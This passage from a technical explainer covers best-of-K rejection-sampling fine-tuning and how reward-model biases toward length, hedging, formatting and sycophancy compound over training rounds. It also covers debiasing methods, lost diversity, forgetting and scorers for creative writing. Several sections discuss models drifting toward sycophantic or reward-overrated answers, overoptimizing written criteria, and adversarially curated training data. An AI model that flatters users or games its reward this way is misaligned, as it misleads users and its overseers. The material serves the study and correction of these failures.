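Fein and colleagues correct for length inside the reward model. They average its internal activations over long correct answers and over concise ones, and treat the difference as the direction that represents length. They then remove that component from each answer's activations before the model computes the score. In the best-of-64 tests, this cut the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. After adjusting for length, it also brought small gains for four of the five reward models, whose corrected versions' choices beat the uncorrected versions' 51.5% to 54.4% of the time. The fifth model's corrected choices won only 46.2% of the time.

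Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty on hedging with the same technique, but it failed for sycophancy. They could not reduce the reward models' preference for agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing it for right ones or causing other problems. Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting points when an answer endorses a false belief. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-K by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score. This method requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a developer who selects strongly for low detector scores will also favor sycophantic answers that the detector misses.

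Removing one bias can make another worse. In the GRPO experiment, Lamparth and colleagues also applied a length penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens. Answers shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but stated confidence rose to 0.84 and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. They attribute these effects to the model dropping hedges, which add length and which the reward model already marks down. They did not test that mechanism directly, and the 41% estimate is imprecise (95% interval 29% to 52%), but runs without the penalty showed no such drop in accuracy. They also found that when people described their own bad behaviour, chatbot answers that endorsed it were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty could conceivably select for sycophancy as well.

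### Changing the reward model's training pairs

Another approach is to fix the bias before the reward model learns it. Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference data so that longer answers had no advantage. On WebGPT's questions, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On dialogue, the correlation hardly changed. Adding training pairs worked better, cutting the correlation by a third to a half with no loss of accuracy. *RRM* also adds pairs, which makes the preferred and rejected answers more similar in length. Its best-of-K results are the most direct evidence that this approach changes which answers are selected.

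Selecting shorter answers does not always give better results. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a case in which its debiased reward model selected longer answers than a rival method did but had a higher length-adjusted win rate.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) changes how much weight each training pair gets. This raised accuracy from 42.0% to 54.3% on hard test pairs, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, but lowered it from 87.6% to 74.0% on easy pairs, where the better answer does. Some loss on easy pairs is expected, because favoring the attractive style had led the reward model to the right answer. A version that weighted pairs by length alone scored 72.0% on the hard pairs and 46.3% on the easy ones, so it had mostly reversed the bias.

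Training against known biases can also miss others. The OffsetBias model in the formatting table is FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several biases. Its preference for bold text fell, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%. Zhang and colleagues found that deleting the suspect pairs instead discards much of the training data and produces a weaker reward model.

Some biases are easier to find if the scorer is built from named criteria. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up weighted rubric items. The preference labels came from a language model working from a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. They also fitted a version in which undesirable traits can never raise the score.

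### Filtering the kept answers

Dong and colleagues' first option, cleaning the emoji out of a winning answer, stops the model from learning to write emoji, but the answer may have won only because of them, and a better one may have lost. Their other option, deleting the answer, avoids that problem but loses a training example. A developer could instead strip formatting symbols from all K answers before scoring them, so that none scores higher because of its formatting.

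Length is harder to remove. In the rice example, deleting C would put D first, which is longer and worse. A 100-word limit would leave A and B, and B would win, but the same limit would ruin the data for a prompt that asks for a short story. Singhal and colleagues tried leaving overlong answers out of PPO training. On WebGPT's questions, the average length fell from 230 tokens to 127 with no significant loss in simulated preference tests, but on the other two datasets training did not raise the reward.

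To find features worth filtering, a developer can use simple counts to compare the kept answers with all the samples they came from. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bias with counts of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers. With 2,048 kept answers, the standard error of the share that have a feature is about 1.1 points when that share is near 50%, so a rise from 50% of all samples to 54% of kept answers would stand out. Such a rise doesn't prove that the scorer is biased, because answers with the feature, such as lists, might be better. To find out, people would have to compare versions with and without the feature.

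The same comparison is useful after a developer corrects the scorer. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that the correction had shifted the problem to another feature. They also proved that test results on a fixed set of answer pairs cannot show whether this has happened, because the outcome depends on which language model the scorer is used with. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer can do a first check with little extra work by ranking the same samples with the old and the corrected scorer, comparing the two sets of winners for length, hedging and agreement, and asking people to judge the winners where they differ.

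## What repeated rounds do to diversity and errors

One round of best-of-K sampling can make an answer at most K times as likely, but over RAFT's ten or more rounds the effects of selection can compound, including the effects of the reward model's mistakes.

### If training copied the winners perfectly

Let F(y) again be the share of the starting model's answers that score below y. All K draws score below y with probability F(y)^K, so this is also the share of winners below y. If fine-tuning reproduces the winners exactly, the second round samples from a model with that new share, and its winners score below y with probability (F(y)^K)^K, or F(y)^(K²). After t rounds the exponent is K^t, so

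t rounds of best-of-K = one round of best-of-K^t from the starting model.

Three rounds with K = 32 take 96 draws per prompt and select as strongly as best-of-32,768. The KL divergence from the starting model is 2.5 nats after one round, 5.9 after two and 9.4 after three. In the earlier example, where the gain in gold score peaked at K = 32, a rough estimate from Gao and colleagues' formula is that a second perfect round would leave 71% of the peak gain and a third would leave 12%.

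Rare errors grow even faster. Take the earlier scorer that ranked one bad answer in 1,000 above everything else. With perfect copying, the share of bad answers after t rounds is 1 − 0.999^(K^t). The last column of this table shows a slower learner, which moves only a tenth of the way from its old distribution to the winners' distribution in each round:

| Rounds, K = 32 | Bad answers, perfect copying | Bad answers, a tenth of the way |
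|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 64% | 1.6% |
| 3 | nearly 100% | 5% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 22% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 54% |

A smaller K delays the increase only slightly. With K = 8 and perfect copying, the share is 6% after two rounds, 40% after three and 98% after four.

The best time to catch such an error is after the first selection. Someone who reads 100 of the model's ordinary answers has about a 10% chance of seeing a bad one, compared with a 96% chance if they read 100 of the answers selected in the first round. The chance is higher because bad answers make up a larger share of the selected set.

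### Why real training is slower

If each round trained the model to reproduce the best-of-8 distribution exactly, 15 rounds would match taking the best of more than 30 trillion draws from the starting model. In practice, after 15 to 18 rounds, single answers from the RAFT model still scored lower on average than the best of 8 from the starting model. If scores are normally distributed, the RAFT average was very roughly equal to the best of five or six draws from the starting model.

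Part of the reason is that two passes over 2,048 examples shift the model's probabilities only partway. The prompts also change each round, and many gains don't compound because they don't carry over to new prompts.

Bad habits may carry over from one prompt to another more easily than good answers do. An emoji fits into a reply to almost any prompt, and emoji spread quickly in Dong and colleagues' early experiment. A slow rise in the average score is therefore weak evidence that the reward model's errors are also spreading slowly.

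### Where repeated selection ends up

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the long-run result of a similar process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They had in mind image websites such as Midjourney, which shows a user four pictures for each prompt and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures end up in public datasets and can become training data for later models.

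In their analysis, the user draws K samples and picks sample k with probability

e^(r(x_k)) / (e^(r(x_1)) + … + e^(r(x_K))),

where r is the reward. This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options. If four pictures have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the user picks them 3%, 9%, 24% and 64% of the time. Strict best-of-4 would always take the last one.

Ferbach and colleagues assume that the next model copies the picks perfectly. They prove that the average of e^r then rises in each round by at least

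((K − 1)/K) × variance of e^r / e^(r_max),

where r_max is the highest reward the starting model can reach. Suppose e^r is 1 for half of a model's answers and 2 for the other half. With K = 2, the guaranteed rise is 0.0625. Once 90% of the answers are of the better kind, it is only 0.0225. Differences in reward are what selection works with, and each round uses some of them up. Strict best-of-K behaves in much the same way, since with normally distributed scores its gain is proportional to their standard deviation.

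In the limit, the variance vanishes and only the highest-scoring answers remain, in the same proportions to one another as in the starting model. The proof requires that the starting model gives those answers some probability. Training with a verifier has a target of the same form, but there many correct solutions to a mathematics problem tie for the top score, so they all remain. A learned reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so the limit is a single answer to each prompt, and everyone who asks for a bedtime story about a dragon would get the same one.

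How the model approaches that limit depends on how the curator chooses. When K is very large, each round with the probabilistic curator multiplies the odds between two answers by e raised to their difference in reward. A difference of 0.01 changes the odds by only about 10% after ten rounds. Strict best-of-K ignores the size of the difference. The theorem is therefore a good guide to RAFT's limit, but not to how fast RAFT approaches it. Ferbach and colleagues also show that t rounds with a very large K match the ideal solution to the KL-penalized problem with β = 1/t, so each extra round weakens the implied penalty.

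They illustrated the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures and trained on 2,500 selected ones. In one test, the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the picture showed an airplane, and the generator ended up making almost only airplanes, which was the intended direction. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward doesn't specify a class, but the shares of the ten classes still grew increasingly unequal because the classifier is more confident about some kinds of picture than others.

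### Mixing in reference data

A developer can limit the drift by adding data from a fixed source to every round, such as real images or samples from the starting model. Let c be the share of the training mix that comes from selection. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r still ends up higher than in the reference data. They also proved that, if c is below 1/K, the KL divergence from the reference data never exceeds

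ln((1 − c) / (1 − cK)).

Suppose an answer is already ρ times as likely as in the reference data. Selection, including strict best-of-K, can multiply that by at most K, so after the next round the factor is at most (1 − c) + cKρ. If cK is less than 1, the factor stays bounded over repeated rounds.

This condition is hard to meet. Selected answers must make up less than a quarter of the mix with K = 4, and less than about 3% with K = 32. In the rare-error example, with perfect copying and K = 32, a mix with one selected answer in 64 would keep the share of bad answers at 0.2%. The share would climb to nearly 10% with one selected answer in ten, and to 50% with one in two. Above the threshold, almost every selected answer is eventually bad, and the reference data only dilutes them.

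Results can be better than this in practice. In the CIFAR-10 test with classifier confidence as the reward, a mix of two-thirds real images and one-third selected generated images kept the classes roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off. The theorem would cover that mix only for K = 2, but the test kept 2,500 of 50,000 images, which suggests K = 20. However, the classifier's bias was mild compared with a flaw that always gets a sample selected.

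### When the curators mislead or change their minds

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) covers the case where a rival company pays some users to pick bad outputs, so that the next model trains on them. The average true reward keeps rising if the covariance between the true reward and the reward these users follow is zero or positive, but may fall if the covariance is negative.

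This is useful for thinking about honest scorers too, since a mistaken choice has the same effect as a malicious one.

In Wei and Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users liked airplanes best and ranked the other classes in a fixed order. When an attack flipped 20% of the preference labels, chosen to do as much damage as possible, the generator drifted toward the classes users liked least. Flipping the same number at random did less harm, though the results varied considerably between runs. Mixing in real images moved the class shares back toward those of the real images, but not toward what users wanted. Reference data keeps a model close to the distribution the data came from, so it helps only to the extent that this distribution is desirable.

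People's tastes can also shift as they see more of a model's output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) move users' preferences slightly toward the model's average output after every round. When the model trains only on selected data, the process can settle on any one kind of output, depending on which has a large enough early lead. In their test, the share of airplanes in a generator's output rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes. When users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate the output instead.

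That is less striking than it sounds, because the users started with a complete preference for one class and their preferences shifted by only 1% per round. Fixed preferences had produced the same takeover in the earlier airplane test. Changing how fast preferences shifted made little difference to the outcome.

When 90% of each training batch was real images, the classes stayed close to equal from either starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data always leads to one stable outcome, but their condition is too strict to use as a guide, because under the experiment's settings it would allow only about one selected image in ten billion.

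Their work on choosing the reference data seems more practical. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each make up at least 8% of the output. An even mix of real classes left all four below that level, even though it made up half of the training data. A reference set weighted to protect them kept all four above 8% while making up only a third of the training data.

### Variety in RAFT's answers

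None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so it's worth comparing the theory with what happened to language models. Dong and colleagues computed five measures of variety, two of which appear here:

| Model | Different words per 100 | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.7 | 0.250 |
| K = 8, temperature 0.7 | 58.1 | 0.230 |
| K = 8, temperature 0.85 | 58.8 | 0.237 |
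| K = 32, temperature 0.85 | 58.9 | 0.245 |
| K = 8, temperature 1.0 | 60.5 | 0.263 |
| K = 32, temperature 1.0 | 61.1 | 0.258 |

All five measures rose at a temperature of 1.0. Most fell at 0.85, and all fell at 0.7. KL penalties made little difference.

Sampling at a low temperature would reduce variety even without selection. If a token is four times as likely as its only alternative, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produces it about seven times as often as the alternative. If a model is trained to match those samples and is then sampled at 0.7, the ratio rises to about 17 to 1, and a third round raises it to about 57 to 1. At a temperature of 1.0, this sharpening doesn't occur.

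The favorable figures for 1.0 don't test what the theory predicts, because they pool the words from answers to thousands of different prompts. A model that always gave the same answer to a given prompt could still score well if its answers differed from one prompt to another. To measure the predicted loss, a developer would have to sample many answers to one prompt and compare them. Some indirect evidence suggests that RAFT stopped well short of collapse. The best of eight answers scored above the average one throughout training, so the answers to a prompt still differed in score.

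### Forgetting

A model can also lose skills that the selected answers don't exercise. Meta trained the third version of Llama 2 only on top-scoring samples from the second, and noticed from reading outputs, not from a benchmark, that it had become worse at writing rhyming lines. For later versions, the researchers added top samples from all the earlier versions. They reported that this improved performance considerably and dealt with the problem, but they published no figures.

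Meta's remedy of reusing samples from earlier rounds differs from mixing in reference data, because a reward model also selected those samples. They can restore skills that a later version of the model lost, but they don't undo a preference that the reward model has had from the beginning.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), including several of RAFT's developers, measured forgetting more carefully in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They trained the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA on Anthropic's dialogue data with repeated rounds of best-of-K selection and fine-tuning. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Ferbach and colleagues' analysis leaves out this kind of loss because it assumes that each model copies its training distribution perfectly. In a real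 model, training on dialogue also changes parameters used for translation.

The researchers compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, training only low-rank adapters, and penalizing changes to the model's outputs. All of them reduced forgetting, and all of them gave up some reward. The best trade-off came from one of the simplest methods, which averages the weights from before and after training:

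new weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after.

A developer can try different values of α without retraining. Lin and colleagues also found that averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, and that using a separate α for each third of the network brought further gains. On Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, this last version raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%.

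Replaying old data did worse than weight averaging on two of three benchmarks, even when the researchers mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as dialogue data. They think this is because the replayed text covered only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Meta may have had an easier job, since a few thousand good poems could be enough to preserve rhyming. Weight averaging reduced the forgetting without eliminating it, but it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which skills are at risk.

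### Refreshing the reward model

Dong and colleagues used the same reward model in every round. Every week, Meta collected new human comparisons of answers from its latest chat models, because a reward model can quickly become inaccurate on answers unlike those it was trained on.

The rare-error example shows why this can work. Before any training, only about 20 of 10,000 random pairs would include one of the bad answers. After one perfect round with K = 32, about 620 would. If people recognize the bad answers, their comparisons now provide plenty of evidence for training the reward model against them. Meta's researchers saw no sign that their reward model's scores were diverging from those of a more general reward model, and suggested that the regular updates might be why.

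A better scorer can only choose among answers that the model still writes, so it matters how early the scorer is corrected. After two perfect rounds, 36% of the answers are still good. A sample of 32 would almost certainly include one, and a corrected scorer could remove the error in a single round. After three rounds, only about one answer in 170 trillion is good, so a sample would almost certainly contain none. The same limit applies to lost variety and forgotten skills. And if people prefer the worse answer, as they sometimes do with flattery, new labels repeat the mistake.

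Refreshing the reward model can also reinforce its errors instead of correcting them. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the language model's answers determine what the reward model learns next. Ordinary training doesn't account for this influence. It pushes the language model toward whatever the current reward model overrates, and the reward model is then retrained on those answers. In small simulations, the trained system first moved toward the best output and then drifted away. This was more likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

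Their remedy adjusts each answer's score according to how the reward model is changing. In the simplest version,

adjusted score = new score + γ × (new score − previous score),

where γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose answer A scored 3.5 before the latest refresh and scores 3.0 now, while B went from 2.6 to 2.8. With γ = 1, the adjusted scores are 2.5 and 3.0, so B wins. The idea is that if retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the score is probably still too high.

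Gauthier and colleagues tested a version for pairwise preferences in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with K = 8 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A frozen language model supplied the preferences in place of people. On 817 questions, another language model preferred the corrected system's answer 242 times and the ordinary system's 201 times, with 374 ties. The corrected system thus won 55% of the decided cases, a small advantage. A second version won 63%, but it consulted the source of the true preferences while selecting answers, which would normally be impractical for a developer.

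Every run in that experiment refreshed the reward model, so we can't tell whether a fixed one would have done better or worse. The researchers also trained only the reward model's final layer, which limited how much it could learn from new comparisons. In their simulations, a larger reward model often made ordinary retraining work much better, so a developer might try a larger model before adding a correction.

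## Use on subjective tasks

Calling a reward model's score wrong assumes that the answer has a true quality. A proof has one, but for a bedtime story or a joke, a developer can observe only which answers people choose. People can disagree about which of two answers is better for different reasons, and some of those reasons make best-of-K a poor way to select training data.

### What a split vote can mean

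If readers choose story A over story B 60% of the time, a reward model learns to score A about 0.41 points above B, whatever the reason for the split.

Perhaps the readers share a standard but apply it unreliably, because the stories are close in quality or the readers are skimming. A reader who picks story A with probability 0.6 on each reading would give the same answer twice only 52% of the time. More labels help in this case. If A is better, a majority of 101 independent votes will favor it 98% of the time.

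Readers may instead have stable but different tastes, so that 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B. Collecting more votes would then only measure the size of the majority more precisely, and "A is better" would still be false for the other 40%.

Some qualities also take longer to judge than labelers have. A plot twist that seems clever on a first reading can make no sense on a second. Labelers may then agree and still be wrong, and extra labels make the reward model more confident in the mistake. Automated tests have the same weakness. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used a writing benchmark that cuts stories off at 4,000 characters before comparing them, so the judge never reads the ending of a longer story. Researchers seem to have measured this problem much less than ordinary disagreement among labelers.

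To distinguish labeling noise from differences in taste, a developer needs several people to judge each pair, and some of them to judge it twice. Common datasets don't allow this; Anthropic's, for example, has one label per pair. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which studied how labelers read the answers they compared, reports that its labelers matched the original choices 59% of the time, close to the 63% that Anthropic's own researchers achieved.

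### How far people agree

Researchers usually report agreement as a coefficient that corrects for luck:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The common versions (kappa, alpha and Gwet's AC2) differ in how they estimate chance and in whether close ratings count as partial agreement, so comparisons between them are rough. In a test by Motwani and colleagues, three annotators with a background in creative writing each compared 500 pairs of stories. Two annotators agreed on about 80% of pairs, but they would have agreed on about 58% by chance because most votes went to the same model. The kappa was 0.55.

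Meta's Llama 2 paper reports an AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 for ratings of helpfulness, with the lower values for models that were evenly matched. For creative work the figures are often lower. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects many of them, including these:

| What people judged | Agreement | Judges and material |
|---|---|---|
| How funny a text is | alpha 0.12 | Crowdworkers, 10,000 texts |
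| How original a joke is | kappa 0.19 | 3 comedians, 240 jokes |
| Story craft | kappa as low as 0.27 | Experts, 48 stories |
| Emotions in sentences from tales | alpha 0.39 | 3 annotators |
| How funny a text is | alpha 0.40 | 7 joke writers, 80 texts |
| Whether a video's humor is dark or regular | alpha 0.72 | 3 annotators |

People agree much more about a joke's type than about whether it is good. The joke writers' agreement of 0.40 may mean that professionals share more of a standard than crowdworkers do, but the two groups rated different texts.

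The choice of material can greatly change the coefficient. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.93 among five people who rated the tension in stories, but notes that the researchers had picked the six stories to differ widely. Best-of-K compares one model's answers to the same prompt, which vary far less, so agreement on them is probably near the bottom of the published range.

These coefficients don't explain why people disagree. The seven annotators in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) could explain their choices between stories. In the disputed pairs that the paper prints, they applied different criteria, but they agreed on a pair in which one story was clearly better. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from taste, although a few selected examples can't show how much.

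### What selection does to a minority taste

Suppose 60% of readers prefer ornate prose and 40% prefer plain prose, and the model already writes in each style at those rates. If a reward model has learned the majority preference and the answers are otherwise equal, it scores every ornate answer above every plain one. Best-of-K then keeps a plain answer only when all K samples are plain, which happens with probability 0.4^K.

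Real answers differ in other ways too, so a very good B can beat an ordinary A. The last column of this table assumes that A has the 0.41-point advantage and that other qualities vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about the spread of scores in RAFT's main test:

| K | Share of B if only style affects the score | Share of B if other qualities also count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
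| 2 | 16% | 36% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 31% |
| 32 | practically none | 27% |

The minority style disappears immediately in the simple case and shrinks slowly in the more realistic one. Further rounds shrink it more, and repeated selection also reduces diversity in general.

Always writing in the style most readers prefer is not necessarily bad. If 60% of readers prefer an ornate style, A, and 40% prefer another style, B, a model that always writes in A pleases 60% of them. A model that keeps the 60–40 mix matches a reader's taste only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so serving the majority is better for a single answer when the developer knows nothing about the reader. But a reader who prefers B and can ask for four versions has an 87% chance of getting at least one in B from the mixed model, and no chance from the model that always writes in A. A majority vote also ignores how strongly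 people feel. If the majority only slightly prefers A and the minority strongly dislikes it, B could be the better style.

Making the selection partly random slows the loss but doesn't stop it. Suppose that for each prompt the developer draws two answers and lets one randomly chosen reader pick. The share of B falls from 40% to 35% in the first round and keeps falling after that, because when the choice is between an A and a B, the reader picks the A more often.

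To hold style B's share at 40%, the developer has to avoid comparing samples of different styles. The developer could sort the samples by style, then keep the best A for 60% of prompts and the best B for the other 40%. With eight samples per prompt, fewer than 2% of prompts would have no B to choose from. The developer could also add the preferred style to each prompt before fine-tuning, so that readers can ask for it. Both methods require someone to know which styles matter, and they work only for differences that are easy to label.

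### Reward models built for writing

General-purpose reward models are worse at judging fiction than at judging ordinary assistant answers. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six public models. The models' preferences matched human judgments on 73% to 79% of pairs in a general dataset, but on only 57% to 70% of pairs of Reddit stories and 53% to 59% of pairs in a second writing collection.

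Several teams have therefore built scorers for writing. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) used stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng et al., 2026) combined human stories with machine-written ones. Li, Lei et al. (2026) hired screenwriters for *Rewarding Creativity*. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan et al., 2026) trained a scorer to check whether a text follows its instructions.

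| Scorer | Training data | Agreement with people | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LitBench* | 43,827 pairs of stories, labelled by upvotes | 78% of 2,480 pairs | Ranking only |
| *StoryAlign* | About 100,000 pairs, most of them built with language models | 75% when picking the best of four | Ranking only, including best-of-16 |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Over 4,000 pairs labelled by screenwriters, plus pairs on which several language models agreed | 68% of 500 pairs | Guiding reinforcement learning |
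| *From Coarse to Fine* | Answers to full instructions, paired with answers to instructions that had lost some requirements | Matches the intended order about as well as people do | Guiding reinforcement learning |

None of the four teams reports using its scorer to select fine-tuning data. The agreement figures also cannot be compared with one another, because random guessing would score 50% on pairs and 25% on a choice of four.

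Upvotes depend on when a story appeared and how many people saw it, so *LitBench* kept only pairs in which the later story had clearly more votes, then balanced the pairs for length. This filtering mattered more than the amount of data. With a small reward model, two much larger but less filtered datasets gave accuracies of only 65% and 70%. The filtered labels still reflect the taste of one forum. When the researchers read 50 pairs, the winners often had a surprising twist or a joke. A model fine-tuned on stories selected with this scorer will probably produce more of both, even when a user asks for something quiet.

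In *StoryAlign*, only about 6,000 of the 100,000 pairs are based on reader behavior, measured by how many people read each story. In about 30,000 others, the losing story is a human-written one that a language model deliberately made worse. Xia and colleagues first tried using human stories as the winners and machine-written ones as the losers. The resulting reward model was right less than 30% of the time, barely better than guessing, probably because it had learned to recognize human prose instead of good stories. Even the final version may rely on a surface feature, since it tends to select stories with an unusual mix of very short and very long sentences.

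#### Do readers like what these scorers pick?

*LitBench* used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked crowdworkers to compare the story the reward model ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest. They chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time. That margin is small for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories, and it would presumably be smaller between the top story and a typical one.

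Part of the drop from 78% is expected because this test counts individual votes. If readers split 60 to 40 on every pair, even a scorer that always picked the majority's favorite would match only 60% of votes. The scorer was also trained on human-written stories but tested on machine-written ones, which may differ from one another in different ways than human stories do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge on the Reddit stories at 73%, did no better than chance on this test.

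Xia and colleagues ran the test closest to RAFT's selection step. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. Several reward models then each picked one story per premise. In less than 30% of head-to-head comparisons, the *StoryAlign* scorer picked the story that people had ranked lower. This is good evidence that it selects better than the other reward models, but it doesn't show how a model would write after training on the selected stories.

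#### Do they improve a model's writing?

The best evidence from human readers comes from reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Creativity* used its scorer to train a 72-billion-parameter story model, then had annotators compare the model's stories with others on 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained model to its starting point by 72% to 18%, and to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 59% to 25%. They also preferred it 63% of the time to a model trained the same way with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which agreed with the screenwriters on only 54% of pairs. A scorer can therefore improve a model in ways that readers notice even if it disagrees with experts on nearly a third of pairs.

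*Rewarding Creativity* credits much of its scorer's advantage to having it write an analysis of both stories before choosing. In *LitBench*, however, a judge that named the winner directly reached 78% accuracy, while one trained to reason first reached 72%. The amount of training data may explain the difference. A plain reward model may need tens of thousands of labelled pairs, while a model that reasons can draw more on what it has already learned about stories. The *Rewarding Creativity* scorer also had a second stage of training that rewarded correct verdicts, which the *LitBench* judges lacked.

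Ren and colleagues' scorer avoids most of the problem of taste by measuring how well an answer follows its instruction. They took writing instructions with several requirements, such as a tone, a format and a length, and had a language model answer versions with some of the requirements removed. The more requirements were removed, the worse the answer should fit the original instruction. The scorer ranked the answers in exactly this order for 78% of prompts, and human annotators did so for 79%. People agree on whether an answer meets such requirements because this is nearly checkable, so the scorer is somewhere between a verifier and a judge of style.

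Reinforcement learning with this scorer raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 57.0 to 64.4 on one automated writing benchmark and from 21.5 to 26.1 on another. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the first score to 59.4 but lowered the second to 16.5. The comparison did not involve selecting among the model's own answers, so it is weak evidence about rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but it shows that whether training appears to help can depend on the benchmark.

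### Language-model judges and written rubrics

A developer who has no preference data for a task can prompt a language model to compare or score the answers, often using a rubric, or written list of criteria. A rubric for condolence letters might include getting the dead person's name right, mentioning something specific about them, and not telling the reader to move on. The first criterion is almost a verifier, so a developer can reject every letter that fails it and use the other two to rank the rest. Unlike best-of-K, this method can reject all K answers. A rubric is also easy to read and change, unlike the weights of a reward model.

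The choice of criteria matters a great deal. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei et al., 2025) compared three kinds of rubric on 300 writing tasks. The standard was the choices of five trained annotators, who could also declare a tie.

| Criteria | Agreement with ChatGPT-4o as judge | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed list for all tasks | 69% | 65% |
| A list for each domain, written by experts | 40% | 59% |
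| Five criteria for each task, written by a language model | 79% | 87% |

The experts' lists did worst. Wu and colleagues think this is because tasks within a domain vary so much that a list suited to one can mislead the judge on another.

#### A model as its own judge

Motwani and colleagues tested whether a model can recognize better stories than it usually writes. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote K stories for a prompt, compared every pair, and selected the story with the most wins. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 preferred these selections to ordinary stories from the same model more than half the time. The advantage grew with K and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter version. This method is best-of-K without a separate reward model. The result suggests that a model's own judgement contains some usable information, although the evidence comes from another language model rather than from human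 readers.

The same researchers then used the model's judgements for reinforcement learning. With a fixed rubric, the training score rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model levelled off at 55% to 65%. When they trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Overoptimization can thus occur with a written criterion as well as with a learned score.

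To fix this, they added a new criterion every 100 steps, up to 13, and gave half of the total weight to the newest one. They also replaced absolute scores with comparisons between pairs of stories. The three annotators preferred the resulting model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. The annotators did not compare it with the model trained on a fixed rubric, so the evidence that the changing rubric works better comes only from automated judges.

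Those judges agreed less with one another. In direct comparisons on one benchmark, the trained model beat its starting point 69% of the time according to GPT-5.2, 65% according to DeepSeek V3.2 and 59% according to Claude 4.5 Opus. But when Claude rated stories one at a time, it gave the trained model a slightly lower average score than the starting model (40.0 against 40.8 out of 100). A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same judge, depending on whether it compares stories or scores them individually.

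Comparisons seem to work better than absolute scores for selecting answers when quality is a matter of taste. When training kept the changing rubric but replaced comparisons with absolute scores, the win rate fell from 74% to 56%. On health questions, where the criteria are easier to check, absolute scores did nearly as well as comparisons. However, comparing all pairs among eight answers takes 28 judgements per criterion, or 364 for a rubric of 13 criteria, whereas a reward model needs only eight scores.

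#### Shared mistakes

A judge that resembles the model in training is likely to miss the mistakes that model makes. Suppose 30% of a model's stories contain a plot contradiction and the judge never detects it. About 30% of the selected stories will also contain one, however large K is, and training on them won't teach the model to avoid contradictions. If the judge scores contradictions highly as clever twists, selection makes them more common. A second language model used to evaluate the result may also fail to detect them.

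There is some evidence that reward models favor machine-written prose. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models did much worse at identifying the best story when a person had written it and the alternatives came from language models. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, all the candidates are machine-written, so the reward model can't favor them over human writing, but it may still favor whichever candidate reads most like typical machine prose.

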